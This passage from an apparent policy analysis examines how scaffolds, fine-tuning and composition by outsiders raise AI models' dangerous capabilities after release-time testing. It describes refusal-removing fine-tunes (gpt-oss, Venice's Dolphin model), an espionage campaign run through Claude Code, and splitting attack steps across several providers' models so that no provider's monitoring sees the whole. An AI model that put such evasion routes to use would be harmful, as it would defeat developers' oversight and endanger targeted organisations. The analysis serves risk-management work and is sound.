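Prediction would be easy if each scaffold added the same amount to every model. A developer could test its model in one scaffold, look up how much the other scaffolds had added to older models, and calculate its model's results in those scaffolds. With 20 models and 50 scaffolds there are 1,000 pairs, but all the results could be worked out from 69 tests, by running one model in all 50 scaffolds and each of the other 19 in any one of them.

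These invented scores show how the method can fail.

| | Basic scaffold | Scaffold with a long memory and many tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 50 |
| Model Y | 30 | 65 |

The better scaffold adds 10 points to Model X, so a tester would expect Model Y to score 40 in it. Model Y scores 65. The extra 25 points come from the pairing, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = (65 − 30) − (50 − 40) = 25

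Suppose the threshold is 60. A developer that used only the basic scaffold would rank Model X as more dangerous than Model Y and place both well below the threshold. But the only system above the threshold contains Model Y. Perhaps Model Y plans badly but writes long, correct sequences of commands, a skill that the basic scaffold never uses.

If the model and scaffold contributed independently, changing the scaffold could never reverse the order of two models. A reversal too large to be chance is therefore good evidence that the two interact. The three fine-tuned coding models in the last section came out in the order SERA, SWE-Lego, Nex-N1 in the OpenHands scaffold, and in the opposite order in Claude Code.

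### How well simple addition works

Most pairs may still be predictable. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method that exam boards use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions. They gave each model and each scaffold its own ability score and added the two:

chance of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

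The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so how much a given gain in ability raises the success rate depends on the starting rate. A scaffold that adds one unit of ability raises a success rate of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises a rate of 5 percent only to about 13 percent.

Ge and colleagues then hid the results of some model-scaffold pairs, where each model and scaffold also appeared elsewhere in the data, and predicted those results. They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen success received a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

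| Method | SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only how hard each task is | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Adds model and scaffold abilities | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Has already seen the hidden results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

Simple addition closed at least four-fifths of the gap between the other two methods. This is the best evidence that testers can predict the capability of a new combination of familiar parts.

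It is weaker evidence about thresholds, because a score averaged over many ordinary pairs would hardly change if one pair did far better than expected, and that is the pair a threshold policy is meant to catch. The method also cannot handle untested scaffolds, and Ge and colleagues left out systems that combine several models. They warn that independence may not last as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. The coding models that changed places were trained that way.

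New tasks were harder to predict than new pairs. When Ge and colleagues hid all the results from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, their best predictions scored 0.696, compared with 0.913 for a method that had seen the results. A developer worried about a kind of attack it has never tested similarly has no results for that attack to base a prediction on.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) also found that the scaffold mattered little, but it compared only two, both of them simple loops in which a model calls a tool and reads the result. The study ran AI agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific fields, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown compounds. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the variation that the study's statistical model could explain, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent.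 Two scaffolds this similar could not explain much of the variation, so the 1.5 percent is weak evidence of how much an elaborate scaffold would matter.

### The same instructions in three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues found a strong interaction in an experiment published in May 2026. They gave three models the same 15 medical, legal and technical requests under four sets of standing instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Two trained coders, who did not know which instructions a model had received, scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how much it helped the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions or explaining when the advice would be wrong. The figures are averages over the 12 requests that left out information the model needed.

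| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask questions first | Propose a plan first | Help the user verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With instructions to help with verification, Claude scored the maximum of 2.00 on all 12 requests, while GPT-4o's score did not change. Llama scored highest with no special instructions, although its differences could be due to chance. Comparing the models as plain chatbots would have put Llama first and would not have shown that Claude could reach the maximum.

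The experiment measured a behaviour related to alignment, not a dangerous capability. Its "scaffolds" were only instructions, with no tools or memory, and each average came from 12 answers. A model may also be more likely to ignore an instruction to explain itself than to ignore a useful tool. The result shows that interactions can be large, but not how common they are in biology or cyberattacks.

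### How many steps magnify an error

Long tasks make prediction harder even without interaction. The model in the software example got each of 20 changes right 90 percent of the time but finished the task only about 12 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it would finish about 67 percent of the time (0.98^20), so a gain of 8 percentage points per step would raise the task's success rate by about 55 points.

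Errors in a forecast grow in the same way. Suppose testers predict that outsiders will raise the success rate to 95 percent a step, give or take 3 points. Even such a precise forecast puts the success rate for a whole 20-step task anywhere between 19 and 67 percent. The relative error grows with the length of the task, because making each step 1 percent more likely to succeed multiplies the overall success rate by about 1.2 over 20 steps and by 2.7 over 100.

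Testers can reduce the problem by scoring each step as well as the finished task. Step scores change more smoothly than the final score, and they show where a system fails. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a system has a 98 percent chance of getting each step right except one, where its chance is only 2 percent. It finishes the task about once in 70 attempts, which looks safely low. If someone adds a tool that raises the weak step to 98 percent, the system finishes two times in three. Testers could have seen from the step scores, but not from the final score, that one tool would be enough.

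This arithmetic simplifies real tasks. Some systems correct earlier mistakes, and failures often occur together because one misunderstanding causes errors in several steps. Testers may also not know all the steps, particularly if an attacker finds a different method.

### When a test does limit what comes later

A low result sets a real limit on later systems when the model lacks something essential and nobody can supply it from outside. For a task in which every step is necessary:

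success on the whole task ≤ best available success on any one step

If no available tool, person or other model can do the weak step of a task more than 2 percent of the time, and the step can be tried only once, no scaffold will raise success on the whole task above 2 percent. If an attacker can tell when the step has failed and try again, 100 independent attempts at 2 percent each give an 87 percent chance of at least one success. The limit is therefore strongest where feedback is slow, attempts are expensive or a failed attempt alerts the target.

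The main difficulty is knowing what outsiders can supply. The model in the laboratory example could not handle equipment, which might have reassured a tester, but the biotechnology company's robots supplied that ability in April. The tester would have had better reason for reassurance if the model could not work out why an experiment had failed, because robots and measurements do not provide a diagnosis, though a second model might.

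An experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues helps separate these cases. They gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt and let them continue. On tasks that involved predicting material properties, one or two steps were enough to beat the usual result. Agents identifying unknown compounds improved only when given almost the entire solution. A scaffold cannot give that much help unless it already contains the answer, so a low score on the second kind of task is a better guide to how later systems will perform. The three models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

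Testers can also limit a claim to what they have grounds for. METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in August 2025 and concluded that it was unlikely to have certain dangerous capabilities, such as spreading and sustaining itself without permission. According to OpenAI's system card, METR judged that this held "with some margin" and would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that it knew of no elicitation technique that would drastically improve performance. If an outsider discovered one, the conclusion would lose that support, and everyone could see that it needed to be reconsidered.

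### What further training can add

Further training is harder to imitate than a scaffold, because testers would have to guess both the method and the data. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asks whether two measurements of a model before further training can predict what that training will achieve. The first is whether the model can perform each separate skill a task needs, and the second is whether it ever produces a complete solution in many attempts.

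Qu tested this on three small language models, including Qwen3-1.7B, using two simple operations on five-digit numbers: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models had to apply two to four operations in a row. Qu prepared several versions of each model with different practice, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for each correct solution.

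| Practice before reinforcement learning | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| First operation only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% | 17.2% |

The version in the second row performed each operation almost perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it never received a reward to learn from. A tester who had checked only the separate skills would have expected too much from the training.

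The opposite mistake was also possible. A version of another model, Gemma-3-1B, also knew both operations but failed all 9,600 attempts at Qu's test problems, which gave no sign that it would solve 48 percent of them on the first try after the same training. Qu found the reason in the training logs. Before training, the model could occasionally solve 6 of the 2,000 practice problems, so the training had some successes to reward.

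A checklist that tests each skill separately could also miss an ability. The version in the last row of the table still failed when Qu asked for the second operation alone, but used it correctly in some complete solutions.

These are toy problems, and Qu does not claim to have shown that testing skills separately adds anything to counting complete solutions. If the pattern holds for large models, a developer should sample many attempts at a dangerous task and treat even one success as a warning. The developer would still have to guess what data outsiders will use. In this experiment, the difference between a model that training could not improve and one that it improved greatly was 100 worked examples, and an integrator could write that many in a few days.

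### Published forecasts and their errors

Researchers have also tried to forecast agents' scores from past trends. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that uses a model's release date to predict its rating on a site where people vote between pairs of chatbot answers, then uses that rating to predict its score on a benchmark. On past results from 38 models, the method's typical error for the best models of the day was 9.5 percentage points. A version that replaced the rating with a summary of other benchmark scores had an error of 8.2 points. Some of these forecasts reached only two months ahead.

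A February 2025 paper gives two forecasts for January 2026. The first assumes the paper's own simple scaffold, and the second assumes the best scaffolds on public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |

They needed two forecasts because the scaffold made so much difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the SWE-bench problems in their scaffold and 62.2 percent in the best public one. The gap on Cybench was much smaller, which they suggest is probably because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it. A small gap between good and bad scaffolds could therefore mislead anyone who forecasts dangerous capabilities, since it may mean only that nobody has yet tried very hard to build better ones.

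The first SWE-bench forecast was much too low. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 74.9 percent for GPT-5, 21 points above the forecast and five months before the forecast date. OpenAI also used simple tools for this benchmark, a command line and a way to edit files. Pimpale and colleagues had said their method might be too cautious because it ignored models trained to reason at length before answering, and GPT-5 is such a model.

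Their forecasts for particular milestones were too uncertain for a developer to base a six-month margin on. They expected agents to match human experts at a set of AI research tasks around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a more precise method that failed at the same point. The method uses a language model to compare how two models solved problems that both got right, then predicts how well each will do on harder ones. Its prediction error was about a fifth that of a baseline that assumed every new model was as capable as the average earlier one. But when calibrated on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Both methods worked as long as progress continued in the same way, but failed when developers changed how models work. A new kind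 of scaffold could cause a similar failure.

A threshold policy needs a forecast of how much outsiders will add to an existing model, but these forecasts all predict how good future models will be. The two SWE-bench columns come closest to what the policy needs, and in them the scaffold alone accounted for 33 points.

### Trying the attacker's changes first

A developer can also make the changes itself and test the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained private copies of the larger version to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

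They compared the altered copies with the original, with three open-weight models from other companies and with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold in biology and cybersecurity. The training helped in biology, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On a set of outside tests, it roughly matched o3. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference, and every version scored below o3 on the hacking challenges.

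OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss, and it released gpt-oss's weights.

This is much stronger evidence than a test of the unaltered model. It replaces a guess about what attackers might gain with a measurement, made by people who probably train models better than most attackers could. It also has several gaps:

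- The scaffolds were basic. Wallace and colleagues say that scaffolds which keep track of progress and divide the work among several agents might have raised the scores.
- They did not combine gpt-oss with other models. They cite research by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt which found that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone.
- Their training data were fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill.
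- They did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

The first gap matters most in cybersecurity. The altered model usually failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. A good scaffold is meant to correct these faults. Wallace and colleagues tried a few simple additions, none of which raised the scores by more than four points, but they did not try a system built by specialists.

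The comparison with o3 has a similar weakness. It can show that gpt-oss is safe enough only if o3 is, and OpenAI had also judged o3 by tests run at release. If a better scaffold would have taken o3 over the threshold, scoring below o3 is little evidence that gpt-oss would stay under it.

Outside reviewers checked the method but did not repeat the experiment because, according to OpenAI, the training took too many resources. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for High capability. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them with METR. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered model scored below o3, but not how far it was from the threshold.

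METR also notes that the study did not consider anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker. If a biology start-up with no bad intentions retrained the model heavily for its own work and published the new weights, an attacker could start from those weights and would need much less than a million dollars.

### GPT-5 inside XBOW's platform

In a case from August 2025, an integrator seems to have found capability that a release-time assessment had missed. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that the main reasoning version did about as well as o3 on hacking challenges and could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. It concluded that the GPT-5 models did not meet the threshold for high cyber risk. OpenAI also described the hacking challenge results as likely "lower bounds", since better scaffolding could raise them substantially.

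XBOW sells an automated service that looks for security flaws in its customers' systems. It put GPT-5 into its platform within days of the model's release. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025), the company's own report, describes results far better than the system card might suggest. The success rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55 to 79 percent. In a short run on real websites and services, the new system broke into nearly twice as many targets as the old one in the same time. The median number of steps needed to build a working attack fell from 24 to 17.

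The two sets of results measured different things. XBOW's 55 percent came from its earlier system, which used a mixture of Anthropic and Google models, so the rise to 79 percent shows what happened when XBOW replaced those models with GPT-5 and kept its platform. XBOW gave no score for GPT-5 outside the platform, so the results do not show how much the platform added to GPT-5.

| Model | OpenAI's tests | XBOW's internal benchmark |
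|---|---|---|
| o3 | About level with GPT-5 | No figure, but XBOW had found it little use |
| Anthropic and Google mixture | Not tested | 55% |
| GPT-5 | About level with o3 | 79% |

The table has the same form as the invented one for Models X and Y, but it lacks the most important number, o3's score in XBOW's platform. If o3 had also scored well below 79 percent there, two models that looked alike in OpenAI's tests would have differed greatly in a better scaffold. XBOW's disappointing experience with o3 suggests such a difference, but it is an impression rather than a score.

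The tasks also differed. OpenAI's challenges covered websites, cryptography and the analysis of finished programs, while the flaws that de Moor and Ziegler discuss are mostly in web applications. GPT-5 could have improved a lot at attacking websites without doing much better on OpenAI's wider mix. XBOW's score also has no fixed relation to OpenAI's threshold, and XBOW says it does not dispute OpenAI's assessment. So the results do not show that OpenAI put GPT-5 on the wrong side of its threshold.

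XBOW also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells the platform it credits with unlocking the model's ability, and it chose the benchmark, the targets and the comparison. Its explanation is specific, though. The platform gives models security tools designed for them and runs teams of specialised agents, with a central coordinator to direct the search. De Moor and Ziegler say that GPT-5 could write unusually long and correct sequences of commands, and so do more in each step. They add that early reasoning models had made the platform worse because they spent too long thinking before looking at the target. If so, the platform suited some models much better than others.

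Independent tests give XBOW some support. Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, found that the model was better than o3 at hacking. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones, and the firm concluded that it would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the model's later results in elite hacking competitions. It came 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93 percent of the human entrants and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. Neither result isolates the effect of a scaffold, but both suggest that GPT-5 was more capable than "about as good as o3" implied.

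In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 occasionally completed two of the easier simulated networks when given a rough plan of the attack, after failing them without one. A smaller version of GPT-5 did even better with a plan, and was the first model to complete the hardest of the five networks. Planning was therefore part of what the models lacked, and XBOW's coordinator is there to plan. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI's plans came from people who knew the solution, while a coordinator has to work out the plan itself.

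OpenAI correctly predicted that better scaffolding could raise the scores "substantially", but that word is too vague for calculating a safety margin. OpenAI could have obtained a number by asking a firm like XBOW to run both o3 and GPT-5 in its platform before the release. That would have filled in the missing cell of the table, at least for the best web-hacking scaffold that OpenAI knew about.

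## Comparing the options on the same cases

If OpenAI had run o3 and GPT-5 in XBOW's platform, it would have learned about one scaffold. Other people were building their own, and no developer can test them all before release. When one of those systems turns out to be dangerous, the outcome depends on who can see it and who can still act. Two of the four cases below are real, and the other two are constructed because neither has a well-documented example.

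### An espionage campaign on a hosted model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who built a system around Claude Code, the company's hosted coding agent, and common security tools. Anthropic noticed them in mid-September 2025 because of their sustained activity. Over the next ten days it worked out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It did not say when the campaign began, so the report does not show how long detection took.

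Outsiders disagreed about how much of the work the model had done. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical operations". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that the company's website applied the same figure to the whole campaign, which may or may not mean the same thing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported doubts about how autonomous the operation was. Murray (2025) wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that some respected experts nevertheless took the operation as a warning to invest in defence at once. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source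 models regulated out of existence, and other critics said defenders had learned too little from the disclosure. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

The dispute matters more for judging how capable the combined system was than for judging who could see the system and who could act.

### A retrained model and its copies

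Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned the creator of the Dolphin models to retrain Mistral-Small-24B, an open-weight model, so that it would rarely refuse a request. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that other people then repackaged the new model 73 times, mostly in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers, and that 77 software projects on GitHub use either the model or Venice's service.

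One of the accounts that repackaged it, Triangle104, published 936 repackaged models with weakened safeguards before the account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face. Copies of those models still circulate. Triangle104 and two other accounts produced 52 percent of all such repackaged models in the study. These counts are approximate because a language model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy.

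### Two constructed cases

Suppose a company sells a product that splits each job into three steps and sends each step to a different developer's hosted model. Each model has a 90 percent chance of success on two of the steps and a 5 percent chance on the third. Any one model working alone would finish the whole job about 4 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). The product gives each model a step it is good at and finishes the job about 73 percent of the time (0.9^3). Each developer correctly records a low score for its own model on the whole job, and sees only one of the three steps when the product is used.

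Venice comes fairly close to this. It sells access to 144 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, alongside models that rarely refuse. But the study does not describe Venice dividing a single job among several companies' models.

In the other constructed case, improvements accumulate slowly. A model scores 50 against a threshold of 70, as in the earlier examples. Over 18 months, ten unconnected parties each add 2 points, through changes such as a better memory, a small fine-tune, or a cheaper way to run many attempts. The developer reassesses the model whenever a single change adds 5 points or more, and none of these does. The tenth improvement brings the best available system to the threshold.

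### The four cases side by side

| Question | Espionage campaign (real) | Venice's model (real) | Product using three developers' models (constructed) | Slow accumulation (constructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a release-time margin have covered it? | Partly: the tools, but probably not the scale | Yes, if testers had removed the refusals first | Probably not | Only until the gains used it up |
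| Which trigger would fire? | Incident | Change to the model, once the original developer knew | Change in integration, if a developer knew | Calendar |
| Who would notice, and when? | The developer, from its logs, after an unknown delay | Anyone watching public repositories, on publication | The product's maker, at once; the developers, perhaps after an incident | Someone who compared new systems with the original |
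| Who is bound? | The attackers, by terms they ignored | The modifier, by any licence terms and perhaps by EU law | The product's maker, by three separate contracts | Each party for its own change, nobody for the total |
| What can still be withdrawn? | Accounts and access to Claude | Official pages and Venice's own service, but not the copies | One model at a time, and the maker can replace it | The model if it is hosted; nothing if its weights are open |

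A margin could have covered Venice's model because retraining a model to stop refusing mainly changes what it is willing to do. A developer that tests a version without refusals has therefore already tested something close to what Venice released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, makes this a general rule by judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get from it through fine-tuning. That maximum is much harder to measure when the outsider teaches the model new skills.

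The espionage campaign used familiar tools, which a good test would have included. The test might not have covered the campaign's scale, since testers seldom run a system against 30 organisations at once. Anthropic wrote that it had expected these abilities to develop but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. A handful of intrusions may also fall well short of the catastrophes that thresholds describe, in which case the model would have passed even with a perfect margin.

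The incident rules would have worked reasonably well here. If the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* had started when Anthropic first noticed the activity, the report would have been due halfway through its investigation. The Code allows for an incomplete first report. The signatory notes what it does not yet know, sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

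It is less clear whether EU law would make Venice responsible for its model. A typical fine-tune uses far too little compute to meet the European Commission's one-third test. But Orrick points to an exception, based on the EU's general guide to product rules, for a modified model that a company puts on the market under its own name or trademark. That might cover Venice's model, whose full name is Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition. If the exception applies, branding would matter more than compute, and a company could avoid responsibility by publishing the same weights under a neutral name.

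The Code's wording covers the product that uses three developers' models, because it counts access to other AI models as an affordance. But nobody has to tell the developers about the product. Orrick notes that the AI Act does not require downstream modifiers to send any information to the original developer, and the maker of this product hasn't modified a model. The developers' logs would also help less than Anthropic's did in the espionage campaign, where each task looked legitimate on its own and the sustained activity exposed the attackers. Anthropic stressed that it could see only the use of Claude. Had the attackers divided their requests evenly among three companies, each would have seen a third of the activity and perhaps none would have investigated.

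Withdrawing one model might not stop the product either. If a developer cuts off access and the maker's next-best model succeeds at that step 60 percent of the time, the product still finishes almost half its jobs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6). The espionage group could have found a replacement too, because it still had the rest of its system after its accounts were banned. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. With a gap of that size, cutting attackers off from a closed model may delay them by only a few months.

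In the slow-accumulation case, the choice of baseline determines whether the developer runs a new assessment. The developer compares each system with the one before it and never sees a gain of more than 2 points. If it compared each system with the model it originally tested, the third improvement would bring the total gain to 6 points and trigger a new assessment. If the gains came at regular intervals, this would happen more than a year before the system reached the threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for successive open-weight releases, a periodic review of whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

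Existing rules deal poorly with small changes that accumulate. The Code lets a signatory treat a new model as similarly safe to an already assessed "reference model", and disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk. Its definition of a reference model appears to allow the newer model, once assessed, to serve as the reference for the next. Ten small gains could then add up to much more than anyone would have accepted at once, although the Code's requirement for a sufficiently wide safety margin should limit this. The one-third test has a similar gap. Orrick says the Commission's guidelines do not specify whether one firm's successive modifications count together, and advises firms to keep a running total in case they do.

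### How the options depend on one another

A new assessment prevents harm only if several other things also go right. Someone has to see the composed system, report it to a developer or regulator who can order a test, get a correct result from the test, and still be able to cut off access. Suppose each of these has an 80 percent chance and they are independent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Making the test perfect would raise the total only to 51 percent. If the weights are public and the chance of cutting off access falls to 5 percent, the total drops to about 3 percent, however good the monitoring is.

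Triggers for retesting therefore depend on monitoring. In the Venice case, a developer that never looked at Hugging Face would have no reason to retest. Monitoring depends on reporting duties, except when a whole system runs through one company's service. Anthropic did not need the attackers to report themselves, but the developers in the three-model case would need the product's maker to tell them about it. A reporting duty also has to specify which changes must be reported, and that requires the developer to publish the assumptions behind its original tests.

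Public weights weaken all of these. The developer has no logs, no integrator account to close, and no way to switch the model off after a bad test result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports more than 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulated after its withdrawal, even though people had discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material.

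Tse and colleagues see platforms that distribute or run models as the main remaining place for identity checks and monitoring. These platforms could, for instance, focus on the three accounts behind half the repackaged models. But Tse and colleagues warn that restrictions on an original model often do not carry over when someone uploads a modified copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

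A margin is the only one of these options that is applied entirely before release, so it still protects people if nobody monitors the model afterward. But without monitoring, a developer has to guess how fast outsiders will improve its model when it sets the margin. In the slow-accumulation case, a guess of half a point a month would have been too low.

### Who pays

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to testing. With the invented figures from earlier sections, a developer that spends $50,000 assessing each of the 50 material changes its customers make a month would pay $30 million a year. That is 6 percent of revenue for the smallest company that California's law treats as large, and sorting the changes by threat would greatly reduce the cost. If 180 integrators near a dangerous capability each paid for one assessment instead, the total would be $9 million, but some of them might have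 little money.

Developers can also pass the cost of reassessment on to customers. Orrick suggests contracts in which customers repay the cost of updating regulatory documents and cover any fine caused by their own breach. This seems fair when one customer's product made the work necessary. It does not help with slow accumulation, because none of the ten parties did enough to be responsible for the cost.

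Monitoring needs skilled people as well as money. Anthropic has a dedicated threat intelligence team, which used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage investigation. A small developer may have no such team, and even a large one can't monitor how its model is used when the weights run on other people's computers. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy.

A wide margin mostly burdens users, who get models later or with more restrictions. For open weights, some of these users have no good substitute. Tse and colleagues list researchers who need to study a model's internals, people without reliable internet access, speakers of languages that large developers neglect, and defenders who run models on their own machines. If a margin is too narrow and the later options fail, misuse of the model harms others. The organisations that the espionage group attacked, for example,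 had no say in any of these decisions.

### Whether open-weight models need larger margins

Tse and colleagues make the strongest case for a larger margin. They argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower capability than a closed model would. Downloaded weights come without a host's filters and account bans, and they reach every kind of user at once. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove safeguards if a professional team will do it and publish the result, which is roughly what happened with Venice's model. A developer's estimate of the remaining risk is also less certain for an open-weight model, because it rests largely on safety training that outsiders may undo.

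In the earlier example, a hosted model due for a new test in six months had to score below 53. An open-weight model would have to score below 17 (70 − 5 − 48) if its developer had to cover two years of gains at the same 2 points a month. A rule that strict would prevent most useful releases.

Opponents reply that two years is the wrong period to count. They prefer to consider marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If another developer would publish an equally capable model in five months, the release gives attackers a five-month head start. The open-weight model's margin would then have to cover only 10 points of later gains, no more than the hosted model's, and a model scoring just under 55 could be released.

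Some evidence supports them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other open-weight models already did about as well, so keeping gpt-oss private would have denied an attacker very little, at least on this test.

But every developer can make the same argument about the others. If each new open-weight model scores only 2 points higher than the last, each adds little risk, but ten releases raise the best score from 50 to 70. This is slow accumulation again, with developers in place of integrators. Tse and colleagues accept marginal risk as a reason for lighter measures on weaker models, but warn that small increases across many releases can add up to a large one. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to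 judge a release alone or as part of a series.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, has tried to combine the two views. It published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports. The details are in 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek will assess open weights separately from its hosted service, and will test any model it plans to open without the service's safeguards. In each area, the model falls into one of three tiers:

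- **L1:** It is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the applicable safety tests.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it is to unacceptable risk, apply strict safeguards and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
- **L3:** It matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if its assessment shows, and its records document, a sufficient safety margin.

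This puts the largest margin on abilities that attackers cannot already download, where the later options matter most. But a model that needs the committee's approval today could fall into the lowest tier a year from now, with the same abilities, because stronger open-weight models have appeared. The safety tests would then have to stop this drift in the tiers, and the committee consists mainly of DeepSeek's own staff.

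Developers also disagree about actual releases. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Tse and colleagues present this as good practice because security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In late September, Anthropic argued that the model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Both companies have an interest in how the release is judged, since Z.AI made the model and helped write the framework that praises its release, and Anthropic sells competing closed models.

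The two sides disagree less than the public argument suggests. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. The remaining question is which capabilities are dangerous, and therefore how large the margin should be.

Developers can reduce the margin they need by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open weights, because retraining cannot recover knowledge the model never had. The defence is weaker against composition, since an integrator can supply the missing material through a search tool or a database.

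Under staged release, the developer hosts the model before publishing its weights, so it can watch what integrators build, retest the model and withdraw it if necessary. Tse and colleagues recommend this for models with moderate risk, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar system in which openness depends on demonstrated safety. Six months of hosting would let the developer measure outside gains instead of guessing at them. If no comparable open-weight model existed when it published the weights, the developer would still need a larger margin, because it could no longer withdraw the model.
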